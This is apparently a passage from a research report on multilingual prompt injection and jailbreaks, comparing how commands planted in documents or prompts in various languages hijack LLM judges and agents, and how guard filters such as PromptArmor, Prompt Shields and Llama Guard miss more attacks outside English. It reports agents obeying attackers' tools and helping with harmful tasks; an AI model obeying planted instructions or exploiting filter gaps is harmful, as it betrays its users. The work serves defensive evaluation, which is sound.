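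Vo and colleagues took queries and passages from a standard English test collection with human relevance ratings. They inserted text in eight languages into the passages. The text was either a command meant to raise the passage's rating or just the query, which can make an irrelevant passage look relevant without giving a command. They then measured the false positive rate, the share of cases in which the model rated a passage as more relevant than people had.

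These are the false positive rates, in percent:

| Injection language | GPT-OSS-20B, command | GPT-OSS-20B, query words | Qwen3-32B, command | Qwen3-32B, query words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| English | 69 | 27 | 54 | 38 |
| Russian | 38 | 30 | 62 | 35 |
| Vietnamese | 28 | 31 | 54 | 36 |
| Hebrew | 28 | 27 | 51 | 34 |
| Arabic | 25 | 28 | 50 | 35 |
| Thai | 22 | 30 | 43 | 35 |
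| Irish | 21 | 25 | 31 | 31 |
| Swahili | 18 | 26 | 35 | 30 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the English command added 47 points to the false positive rate, while commands in the other seven languages added about 4 on average. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, where the English command added 28 points and the others about 21 on average. Commands in Irish and Swahili had the least effect on both models, which fits the idea that poor language support gives some protection, though the Swahili command still raised Qwen3-32B's rate 9 points above its baseline.

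The paper's table gives baseline false positive rates for clean passages of 22% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen3, but its text gives 19% and 23%. The discrepancy matters only for the small effects. The Irish command appears to have made GPT-OSS slightly stricter relative to the table's baseline and slightly more lenient relative to the text's. The Swahili rate of 18% is below both baselines.

The effect of planted query words varied much less with language. For GPT-OSS, they added 5 points in English and an average of about 6 in the other languages. For Qwen3, they added 12 points in English and an average of about 8 in the others. This is probably because query words work through the model's existing task of connecting the passage to the query, whereas a command has to divert the model from that task. A translated query still provides a connection as long as the model recognises its meaning.

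This difference matters for retrieval because query words can affect a component even when a command would not. A reranker might place a document higher because it contains the user's question in Thai, even if a Thai command in the same document had no effect. However, Vo and colleagues did not test a full retrieval system.

Their experiment also provides most of the available evidence about planted commands in lower-resource languages, but it measured ratings rather than actions. To inflate a rating, a model only has to output a different number, while an agent has to call a tool to send an email or store a memory. We can't tell from this experiment whether Swahili commands would have even less effect on agents, or more.

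### What PromptArmor removed

Vo and colleagues then tested a defence called PromptArmor. It uses a language model to find and delete the planted text before the judging model reads the rest, whereas a guard model only labels the passage.

The filter nearly erased the differences between languages for planted commands. With it, GPT-OSS had false positive rates of 19% to 25% across the eight languages, and Qwen3 had rates of 28% to 30%. Qwen3's rate for Russian commands fell from 62% to 28%. GPT-OSS's highest remaining rate was for English commands, so the filter did not do worse in the less common languages. The researchers attribute this to the same multilingual ability that lets models follow foreign commands.

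The results for query words are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, PromptArmor usually fails to remove them because models don't treat a repeated query as an attack. Yet in the paper's table, the false positive rates after filtering were 19% to 21% for GPT-OSS and 28% to 30% for Qwen3, about as low as for commands. The researchers also describe a modified version that looks specifically for planted queries and removes nearly all of them. The table may show results for that version, although this isn't stated in the caption.

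Alternatively, the filter may lower the ratings by deleting too much. The researchers read some of the filtered passages and found that the filter had sometimes removed or altered legitimate text. A passage that has lost relevant text may get a lower rating whether or not the planted words are still there. Running the filter on clean passages and judging the results would have tested this, but those cells in the table are blank. Without them, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding the planted text, or why Qwen3's filtered rates remained above both of its published baselines.

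### Understanding a command and obeying it

The chance that a model acts on a planted command has two parts:

chance of acting = (chance that the model understands the command) × (chance that it obeys a command it understands)

According to the comprehension explanation, foreign-language commands fail mainly because models understand them poorly. This fits several results. Irish and Swahili commands did worst in the relevance study, query words lost less of their effect than commands did, and English commands kept working when only the surrounding document was in another language.

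This explanation doesn't fit GPT-OSS-20B well. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested the same model on documents in other languages that contained the evidence it needed, with task instructions either in English or in the language of the documents. Accuracy was about 6 points lower when the instructions were not in English, and about 5 points lower for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. So the model does follow instructions better in English, but a gap that small can't easily explain why commands in the relevance study lost over nine-tenths of their effect outside English. The comparison is rough because the tasks and languages differ.

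The Thai results suggest the same thing. Thai query words raised GPT-OSS's false positive rate by 8 points, more than English ones did, while a Thai command left the rate at the baseline. The model evidently recognised some Thai, so it is unlikely that the command was completely incomprehensible to it. It may still not have understood the command, because understanding a whole instruction is harder than recognising a few words.

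A model can also ignore a command in a language it knows well. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B never stored the false memory in 250 attempts, all in English, although measurements of its internal activity showed some attention to the command. The same model readily followed English commands in the relevance study. The difference must have come from the task or the wording, which could also explain differences between translations.

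Poor translation is another rival explanation. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested harmful requests from users in four African languages and concluded that translation quality was the critical factor in whether the requests succeeded. If a command fails because it is garbled, an attacker could fix it with a fluent speaker or a better translation system, but better translation won't help if the model itself is the obstacle. The peer-review study used machine translation, so its results can't separate the two explanations. Vo and colleagues do not describe how they checked the quality of their injected text.

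A foreign sentence may also look out of place in an English passage. GPT-OSS rejected relevant passages slightly more often than usual when they contained a Swahili command, perhaps because it treated the command as irrelevant text. If so, a Swahili command might be more effective in a Swahili passage. None of the four studies tested a translated command in a document written in the same language.

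Researchers could test comprehension directly by asking the model to translate or explain each planted command it failed to obey. If it could, something other than poor comprehension would have to explain the failure. The work on direct requests to Grok models already includes a similar check.

Evidence from inside one model suggests that it processes planted commands in Chinese much as it does in English. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained a detector to use Qwen3-8B's internal activity to recognise whether the model had encountered a planted command. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a case with a command higher than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained only on English scored 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, while one trained only on Chinese scored 0.953 on English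 and 0.976 on Chinese. The Qwen models come from a Chinese company and handle Chinese well, so this result is only weak evidence about languages such as Swahili or Irish.

### Would better multilingual models lose this protection?

If incomprehension is part of what protects a model, better language skills will remove it. Suppose that a model understands 40% of Swahili commands and obeys half of those it understands, so that 20% succeed. If its successor understands 95% and still obeys half, 47.5% will succeed. To keep the rate at 20%, the successor would have to obey only about 21% of the commands it understands. (These figures are invented.)

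Shi and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better were in some cases easier to attack, and they caution against mistaking a lack of ability for security. They do not apply this point to languages, but it fits there too, since a model that ignores hidden commands in Irish may also ignore requests from users who write in Irish.

Failing to understand low-resource languages may no longer protect strong models much from planted instructions. In 2024, GPT-4 gave relevant answers to 80% of requests in such languages. If it understood all of those, understanding the rest could have raised its rate of obeying by at most a quarter, with nothing else changed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found that Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally capable as agents in seven languages, including Urdu and Telugu, and that language had only a limited effect on whether users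 could get them to help with harmful tasks. The paper tested users' own requests rather than planted text, but we would expect these results if the models had little of this protection left.

Better comprehension can also help a model resist hidden commands, because a model has to understand a Swahili command to recognise that it came from a document and not from the user. PromptArmor relies on this ability, and it worked on commands in all eight languages. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not store a false memory, it often explicitly refused, which suggests that it had understood the command. Other models more often silently ignored the command.

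How better language skills affect vulnerability depends on whether a model's training to resist planted commands carries over to other languages as fully as its ability to follow them. If both carry over, vulnerability should become similar across languages, at a level that depends on how good the training is. If only the ability to follow commands carries over, a model could become more vulnerable in Swahili than in English, even though Swahili commands currently work less well. The relevance study doesn't show which is happening. Its Qwen3 model was more vulnerable than its GPT-OSS model in every language except English, but the two come from different companies and differ in much more than language skills.

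Developers are in the best position to find out whether hidden instructions work better or worse in other languages, because they can run the same test on successive versions of a model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists prompt injection among the risks it tested in agents, but its summary gives no results by language. A useful test would place instructions written by native speakers in documents in the same language, and record separately whether each model understood the instructions and whether it obeyed them.

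## Are agents easier to hijack when the user writes in another language?

*MAPS* (Hofman, Rachmil and colleagues, 2025), the main multilingual test of attacks on agents, suggests that agents are easier to hijack when the user writes in a language other than English. For an agent running GPT-5-mini, it reports an average attack success rate of 32.7% in English and 47.3% in eleven other languages. This is weaker evidence about poisoned documents than it seems, because some of the attacks were in the user's own prompt and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers translated the attacks or only the users' requests.

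### Translated tasks in an English environment

Hofman and colleagues built MAPS by translating 805 tasks from four English benchmarks. Three of these measure ability: GAIA (research questions that require tools), SWE-bench (software bugs) and MATH. The other 400 tasks come from a security benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The version of MAPS published at EACL in March 2026 covers eleven languages, all fairly well resourced. The researchers name the lack of languages such as Amharic and Uyghur as a limitation.

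Google Translate produced a first draft of each translated task, and language models checked and improved it. Bilingual reviewers then read about 2,000 translations and judged 97% of the security tasks in their sample usable. The agents' standing instructions and tools stayed in English, so an agent might have to carry out a Hindi task with English tools.

With GPT-5-mini running all four agents, accuracy on GAIA fell from 55.3% in English to an average of 46.2% in the other languages. It barely changed on MATH (82% to 81%) or SWE-bench (32% in both). Hofman and colleagues say this is because maths problems and bug reports consist largely of symbols or code, which leaves little to translate. Some of the loss on GAIA may come from the translations themselves. LILT, a translation company, has since re-audited the GAIA tasks in five of the languages because a translation can read well and still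 make a task invalid or unsolvable.

### Attack success by language

ASB has ten agents, including a system administrator and an online shop manager. The attacker can add tools of their own to an agent's toolkit, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses them. These are the attack success rates in MAPS, in percent:

| Language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, agent may translate | GPT-5-mini, always translated into English | Qwen2-7B |
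|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | – | – | 48.2 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.7 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 59.2 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| Korean | 53.0 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 57.0 |
| Portuguese | 57.0 | 39.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
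| Russian | 39.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 61.5 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 57.6 |
| Average without English | 47.3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 57.2 |

GPT-5-mini was more vulnerable in every other language than in English. Attacks succeeded 39% to 43% of the time in six languages and 53% to 59% of the time in five others. If each rate comes from 400 attacks, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the increase over English is much more certain for the higher group than for the lower one.

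The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain the clusters, since Portuguese is 18 points above Spanish. The agent's general ability doesn't explain them either. On GAIA, Japanese was GPT-5-mini's best language after English, and Spanish was its second worst, yet attacks worked far more often in Japanese than in Spanish.

Qwen2-7B, an older and smaller model, was also more vulnerable outside English, by 9 points on average. But the languages ranked differently, with Chinese having the highest attack success rate for GPT-5-mini and the lowest for Qwen2-7B. The correlation between the two models' rates is about −0.34, but with only eleven languages, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Hofman and colleagues think Qwen2-7B resisted attacks better in Chinese and Japanese because its developers trained it well in those languages.

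The size of the gap for Qwen2-7B is uncertain too. Another table in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same model, gives an English rate of 53.4% instead of 48.2%, with Arabic and Japanese below English. In that table, repeated runs in the same language differed by less than 2 points, so chance variation doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### What happened when the agent worked in English

If the other languages themselves caused the extra vulnerability, translating everything into English should remove it. Hofman and colleagues tested this in two ways with GPT-5-mini. Always translating the input into English lowered the average from 47.3% to 40.4%, closing about half of the gap with English. Letting the agent decide whether to translate lowered it to 43.3%, closing about a quarter.

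These averages depend heavily on Chinese and Portuguese. Without those two languages, always translating lowers the average only from 45.0% to 42.1%, and letting the agent choose lowers it to 44.6%. In Hebrew, always translating made attacks more successful.

Hofman and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to differences in how the model handles languages. This explanation fits poorly with the compulsory translation test, in which the model received English text. Another possible explanation is that translating a task into Hebrew and back changes its wording, and with it the success rate. A comparison with reworded English tasks would have shown how much of the gap comes from rewording, but the paper reports no such test.

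### Did the researchers translate the user or the attacker?

According to the paper's data description, adversarial prompts from ASB were "preserved exactly", but according to its discussion, direct translations of English attack prompts were enough to make agents break their rules. The appendix doesn't clarify whether the ASB attack prompts were translated.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that at least part of the attack text was translated. MAPS has 400 security items, which matches the number of attack tasks in ASB (400) rather than the number of user tasks (50). The instructions to the bilingual reviewers also describe these items as tasks that probe unsafe or manipulative instructions. Both statements could be true if the researchers translated each attack task but kept the standard wording around it in English.

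If the attacks in MAPS stayed in English, the experiment varied the query language, and people who write in Hindi were more vulnerable to English attacks. If the researchers translated the attacks, the experiment varied the injection language, perhaps together with the query language. Its results would then contrast with the studies of commands hidden in documents, in which translation usually made the commands less effective.

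Hofman and colleagues used both direct prompt injection, where the attacker's text is added to the user's prompt, and indirect prompt injection, where it is placed in a tool's response. Only the indirect attacks resemble a poisoned document, and the MAPS paper doesn't give separate rates for the two types. ASB can also poison the database from which an agent retrieves past plans, but the paper doesn't list this among the attacks used.

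In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the original benchmark, direct attacks on Qwen2-7B succeeded 55.2% of the time and indirect ones 9.0%. If the same rates applied in MAPS, about 85% of the attacks would have to be direct to produce its English rate of 48.2%. Another set of runs in the 2024 paper had rates of 73.5% and 9.25%, which would make the direct share about 61%. Either way, more than nine in ten successful English attacks on Qwen2-7B would have come through the user's prompt.

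In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o was about equally vulnerable to direct and indirect attacks (60% and 62%), but we can't assume the same for GPT-5-mini. An unknown share of the headline increase from 32.7% to 47.3% may therefore involve tool responses, and the rest is weak evidence about documents.

A cleaner experiment translates only the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, did this with 1,220 recorded agent steps in five languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and kept every tool call and tool result identical. But they tested guard models that judge an agent's next step, so their results don't show whether the agent itself would have obeyed a planted command. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents and found that switching the coding prompts from English to Traditional Chinese made attacks more successful against some and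 less successful against others.

### When the user is the attacker

In *Helpful to a Fault*, the February 2026 study that found only a limited effect of language, the user was the one seeking harm.

An automated attacker posed as an ordinary user and tried to get the agent to complete a harmful task over several messages. It had up to ten plans for each task and up to ten turns for each plan. The researchers measured how quickly it succeeded, using a hazard ratio:

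hazard ratio = (chance that the next plan succeeds in this language, if all earlier plans failed) / (the same chance in English)

A ratio of 2 means that each new plan is about twice as likely to succeed as in English. The researchers compared languages within each harmful task, so differences in task difficulty did not distort the result.

The study tested three models in six languages besides English. In 13 of the 18 combinations, misuse did not clearly differ from English, as the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two included 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. The pattern doesn't follow the amount of text online in each language, since French, where Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse, has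 far more than Telugu, where Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse.

The transcripts suggest that in Hindi and Telugu, Qwen3-Next often attempted the harmful task but failed to achieve the attacker's aim because it used the translated tools imperfectly. A lack of skill may therefore have provided some protection, even though the model did almost as well on harmless single-message tasks in Telugu (76 out of 100) as in English (79).

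To resist misuse, a model has to recognise that a requested action is harmful, but to resist hijacking it has to recognise that a command didn't come from its user, even if the action looks harmless. For example, an assistant should forward last month's invoices when the account owner asks, but not because of an instruction in a supplier's email. A model could be very good at refusing dangerous requests in Urdu and still follow that instruction.

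The direct attacks in ASB fall somewhere between the two. The user is the victim, but the hostile text is in the user's prompt, so the agent can't recognise it by its location. Some of the attack tasks are also openly destructive, and a model might refuse them for that reason alone. If a model refuses less reliably outside English, attacks could succeed more often there even if the model is no worse at distinguishing its user's instructions from an attacker's.

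But refusals can't explain all of the increase with Qwen2-7B. In the original English tests, the model refused only 7.7% of direct attacks. Even if every refusal had become a successful attack, the success rate would have risen by less than 8 points, but in MAPS it rose by almost 17 for German.

### How agents fail in weaker languages

MAPS does not show how agents behave when the whole environment is in the user's language. In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated the tools, databases and simulated users as well as the tasks. Their benchmark has 699 tasks in 23 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Tamil, but it does not include any attacks.

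All five models tested did worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The average success rate on a single attempt fell from 51.3% to 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 45.9% to 36.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Translation quality may explain part of the gap, since translations into low-resource languages scored somewhat lower (3.9 out of 5, against 4.3 for high-resource languages). That comparison is uncertain because human experts graded the high-resource translations and GPT-5.6-Sol graded the low-resource ones.

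Kuang and colleagues also had a model classify 1,600 failed attempts in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong final results were the most common problem in all four languages. But tool errors and control failures, especially unproductive loops, made up a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil. In Tamil, agents also sometimes called a tool with arguments in the wrong language.

Extra tool calls could increase exposure to planted text. On shopping tasks, agents working in low-resource languages made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls as in English, perhaps because they had to repeat and reword their searches. If each result independently had a 2% chance of containing a planted command (an invented figure), an agent that made 10 calls would have an 18% chance of meeting at least one, and an agent that made 18 calls would have a 30% chance. Exposure wouldn't rise this much on every task.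 On a separate set that included food delivery and travel bookings, the number of tool calls was within about 13% of the English figure.

Agents also switched out of the user's language more often when it was a low-resource language. In a sample of attempts where the agent switched, it switched to English 91% of the time, often in a short remark before using a tool. Users who can't read English would find it harder to tell from these remarks that the agent had started doing something they hadn't asked for.

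Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LOWAGENT*, tested web agents on six websites that they built in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Each site has the same functions and the same tasks in every language. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for six of the eight models:

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
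| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 24.9 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 6.4 |

The losses in accuracy differ greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept over 90% of its English accuracy in Amharic, while Llama-3.1-8B kept about 16%. GPT-6 Luna did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu.

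An agent that fails at the user's task can still be hijacked. One that can't complete a purchase in Amharic would probably also fail at a planted task with many steps, but a single harmful tool call can be much easier than the user's task. In the original ASB tests, Qwen2-7B completed fewer than 10% of its English tasks with no attack present, yet direct attacks got it to use the attacker's tools more than half the time.

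An agent can also do something the user didn't want when there is no attack. In one of Monjur and colleagues' examples, an agent completed a shopping task correctly in English, but in Bengali it skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the user's price limit. A planted command could have produced the same result. A multilingual attack test therefore needs to run every task without the attack as well, or it will count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, probably more often in languages the agent handles less well.

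## Do filters protect every language equally?

Filters don't protect every language equally. In published tests, many guard models miss more harmful text in other languages than in English, and at least one filter instead raised far more false alarms in other languages. Microsoft, Google and Amazon list the languages in which they have tested their filters, but their language documentation gives no error rates.

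### How developers train a guard model

A guard model is often a small language model retrained to label text. In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) started with SeaLLM-v3-7B-Chat, a chat model for Southeast Asian languages. They collected 29,604 English prompts labelled safe or unsafe and used Google Translate to translate them into nine other languages. Using 5% of the prompts, they trained the model to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". To save computing power, they left the original weights W unchanged and trained two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the adapted layers use W + AB. The model detected 15% of the unsafe test prompts before training and 97% after.

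Most labelled examples are in English, so developers usually rely on translation for other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for 46 languages with about 1.25 million training and evaluation examples, of which 38% are in English and the rest are translations.

A guard can also pick up shortcuts. If every training example that mentions a weapon is unsafe, the guard may flag history lessons too. To prevent this, the makers of *HaloGuard 1.0* paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, did something similar for commands planted in web pages. Each page with a command has a copy without it, and they trained a small detector to minimise

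loss = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

x⁺ is the page with the command, x⁻ is its clean copy and f(x) is the detector's score. BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises wrong labels. The last term penalises the detector when the page with the command scores less than m above its clean copy, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Shan and Yang took their safe prompts from one dataset and their unsafe ones from others instead of pairing them, so differences in style may explain part of the 97%. They also trained and tested their guard on prompts from the same datasets and translation system, which gave it an advantage over the products they compared it with.

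### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many guards produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a text. That choice affects two rates:

detection rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

false-positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

Lowering a filter's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate. Google's filter, Model Armor, has three settings. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the strictest flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation, at a high risk of false positives. Researchers often compare detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. For example, *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) focuses on detection with at most 1% false positives.

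A threshold that works in English may not work in another language. Suppose that harmless English texts score 0 on average and attacks score 3, that both sets of scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 2.33. The table shows what happens if the scores shift in another language and the threshold stays where it is:

| Language (all figures invented) | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
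|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 75% |
| All texts score 1 point lower | 0.04% | 37% |
| All texts score 1 point higher | 9% | 95% |
| Only attacks score lower, by 1.5 points | 1% | 20% |

If a guard's scores for all texts in a language shift by the same amount, a separate threshold for that language restores the English detection and false-alarm rates. If only the attacks score lower, the guard is worse at telling attacks from harmless texts, and no threshold can fix that. Detecting 75% of attacks would then mean flagging 20% of harmless texts. Operators need both rates for each language to know which problem they have.

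*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which the detection rate alone would mislead. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to filter 179 emails per language, nine of them phishing. The published percentages imply that it caught eight of the nine phishing emails in English and all nine in Bangla, but it also wrongly flagged 52 legitimate emails in Bangla and only four in English. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English, compared with an average of 24.1% in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

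False alarms matter a lot for agents, which may read many pages for a single task. Chen and colleagues tested models on attacked pages and their clean copies. Because there is one clean page for every attacked page, the detection rate is roughly 2 × accuracy − 1 + the false-positive rate. These are some of the results for pages in HTML, with all languages combined:

| Model | Attacked pages detected (calculated) | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
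|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (their own detector) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

If errors on different pages were independent, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag at least one page in 79% of tasks with ten clean pages. For BrowseSafe-Guard, the figure would be 13%, though its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

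### Which languages do vendors cover?

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page describes a filter that checks both user prompts and documents. Microsoft trained and tested it on eight languages, and warns that it might work in others "but with varying quality". Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give a similar warning and list nine languages in which Google tested the filter it uses to detect planted commands and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

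Amazon's list is much longer. In June 2025, AWS promised support for up to 60 languages in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, in the edition for its European cloud, now has 84 entries for prompt attacks in the Standard tier, with some languages counted twice because they have two scripts. "Supported" means that Amazon has tested the filter in that language, and "optimized and supported" means that it has also tuned the filter for it.

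| Filter | Trained or tuned for | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 8 languages | The same 8 |
| Google Model Armor | Not stated | 9 languages |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 17 languages | 84 languages and script variants |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | The same 3 |

Smaller developers differ just as much in the language coverage they claim. The documentation for *prompt guard oss small*, an open model, lists nine languages used in training and evaluation, including Catalan and Galician, and warns that its performance in other languages has not been established. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained on 13 languages and intended for 100. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, the 86-million-parameter version was trained on attacks in English and other languages, which the page doesn't name, while the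 22-million-parameter version suits developers who handle only English text.

Coverage can also vary between filters in the same product. AWS lists Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Zulu as supported for denied topics (subjects a customer has banned) but not for prompt attacks, and warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. So a bank whose assistant speaks Zulu could have a supported filter to stop it from discussing investments, but none for prompt attacks written in Zulu.

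Protection also depends on where data is processed. Some Google customers require their data to stay in one country. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* shows that Model Armor then has no multi-language detection in Japan, India, Brazil and several other places. In Seoul, the filter for planted commands is unavailable, even though Korean is one of the nine tested languages. Customers can restore these features by letting Google process the data elsewhere.

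### How large are the measured gaps?

Shan and Yang tested existing guards on their translated prompts. These are the detection rates, in percent:

| Guard | Ordinary unsafe prompts, English | Ordinary unsafe prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreak prompts, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.78 | 49.63 | 41.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74 | 29.40 | 21.91 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45 | 45 | 45 |

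The paper reports that Llama Guard's detection rate fell by 18 points, from 58.78% to 41.02%, for multilingual jailbreaks. But that comparison changes the type of prompt as well as the language, and the jailbreaks came from different datasets and included some in English. The like-for-like drop is about 9 points, from 58.78% to 49.63%. Without a separate result for English jailbreaks, we can't tell how much of the further drop to 41.02% is due to language.

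Llama Guard 3 1B barely worked in any language, even though it appears to protect them all equally. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, was only 36%. Given the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts in the test, it must have flagged about 46% of the safe prompts, slightly more than the share of unsafe prompts it flagged.

In Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, the size of the gap depends on the test set. They trained their own guard, MrGuard, in English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. They then compared it with five others in those languages and in three it had not seen, which on the RTP-LX test were French, Hindi and Swahili. The scores are F1, which combines detection and precision:

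| Guard | Training examples | RTP-LX, five languages | RTP-LX, three others | Aya, five languages | Aya, three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 other | 91.0 | 86.9 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English | 78.5 | 61.4 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| WildGuard | 86,800 English | 65.4 | 34.3 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| DuoGuard | 1,679,000 English, 100,000 other | 61.0 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
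| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English | 53.5 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not known | 45.8 | 45.9 | 79.2 | 82.0 |

WildGuard's score fell by almost half on RTP-LX but rose slightly on Aya. A vendor could therefore report a large language gap or none, depending on the benchmark.

The number of non-English training examples doesn't explain the results either. DuoGuard was trained on 100,000 of them and did worse on RTP-LX than GuardReasoner, which was trained on none. MrGuard and GuardReasoner started from models many times larger than DuoGuard's, and both generate reasoning about a prompt before labelling it, so their better results may have little to do with the languages in their training data.

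The most recent evidence on lower-resource languages comes from *AfriGuard* (October 2026), which compares prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. Strong general-purpose models kept much of their English safety performance, but dedicated guard models did much worse in the African languages. This fits the results for PromptArmor, which relies on a general-purpose model and removed planted commands about equally well in eight languages. A large general-purpose model may therefore be the better filter for Swahili or Hausa, but it costs more to run, and the web-page tests show that it can raise many false alarms.

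### Is the language harder, or just the prompt?

When a model fails on a Swahili prompt, there are several possible reasons. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to refuse in any language, or the translation may be bad. An average failure rate mixes these together. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them in their May 2026 study of guardrails, by which they mean the models' own refusals rather than separate filters. They sent 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and fitted this formula to the 1.9 million responses:

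P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θⱼ, the general safety of model j
- δⱼL, how much safer or less safe model j is in language L
- βᵢ, the difficulty of request i in English
- γL, the extra difficulty of language L across all requests
- τᵢL, any further difficulty of request i in language L
- αᵢ, how sharply request i separates safer models from less safe ones

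For example, suppose that α is 1, θ + δ is 2 and β is 0.5 (all values here are invented). In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to 77%. If one request also has τ = 1.5 in that language, the chance of a safe response to that request falls to 43%. This drop would be hard to see in an average over hundreds of requests.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ. If every request is harder in Swahili, the language could be harder overall (γ), or each request could have its own problem in that language (τ). The researchers therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in all languages and held their τ close to zero, which gave the other requests a fixed point of comparison.

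The researchers found that difficulty was often specific to a request. τ was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of the remaining requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve theft, property crime and weapons. Without τ, the formula was also worse at predicting responses they had held back (an AUROC of 0.888 instead of 0.940).

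Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the extreme cases were severe mistranslations. In one, a request about starting a car without its key became a request about warming a car. Answering the mistranslated question is not a safety failure, but a simple average would count it as one in that language.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often giving a safe answer to a prompt on one attempt and an unsafe answer on another. Testing each prompt only once is therefore less reliable in those languages.

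The formula confirmed that some models are less safe in English and that poor translations or unusually easy prompts did not cause this result. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In a second dataset with a different mix of languages, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal.

The estimates for individual requests are less certain. When the researchers replaced English with another language as the baseline, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average, though this is far more than chance would produce. Researchers could apply the same method to guard models to find out whether a filter is weak in Swahili generally or only on certain topics and badly translated prompts.

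### Harmful requests and planted documents

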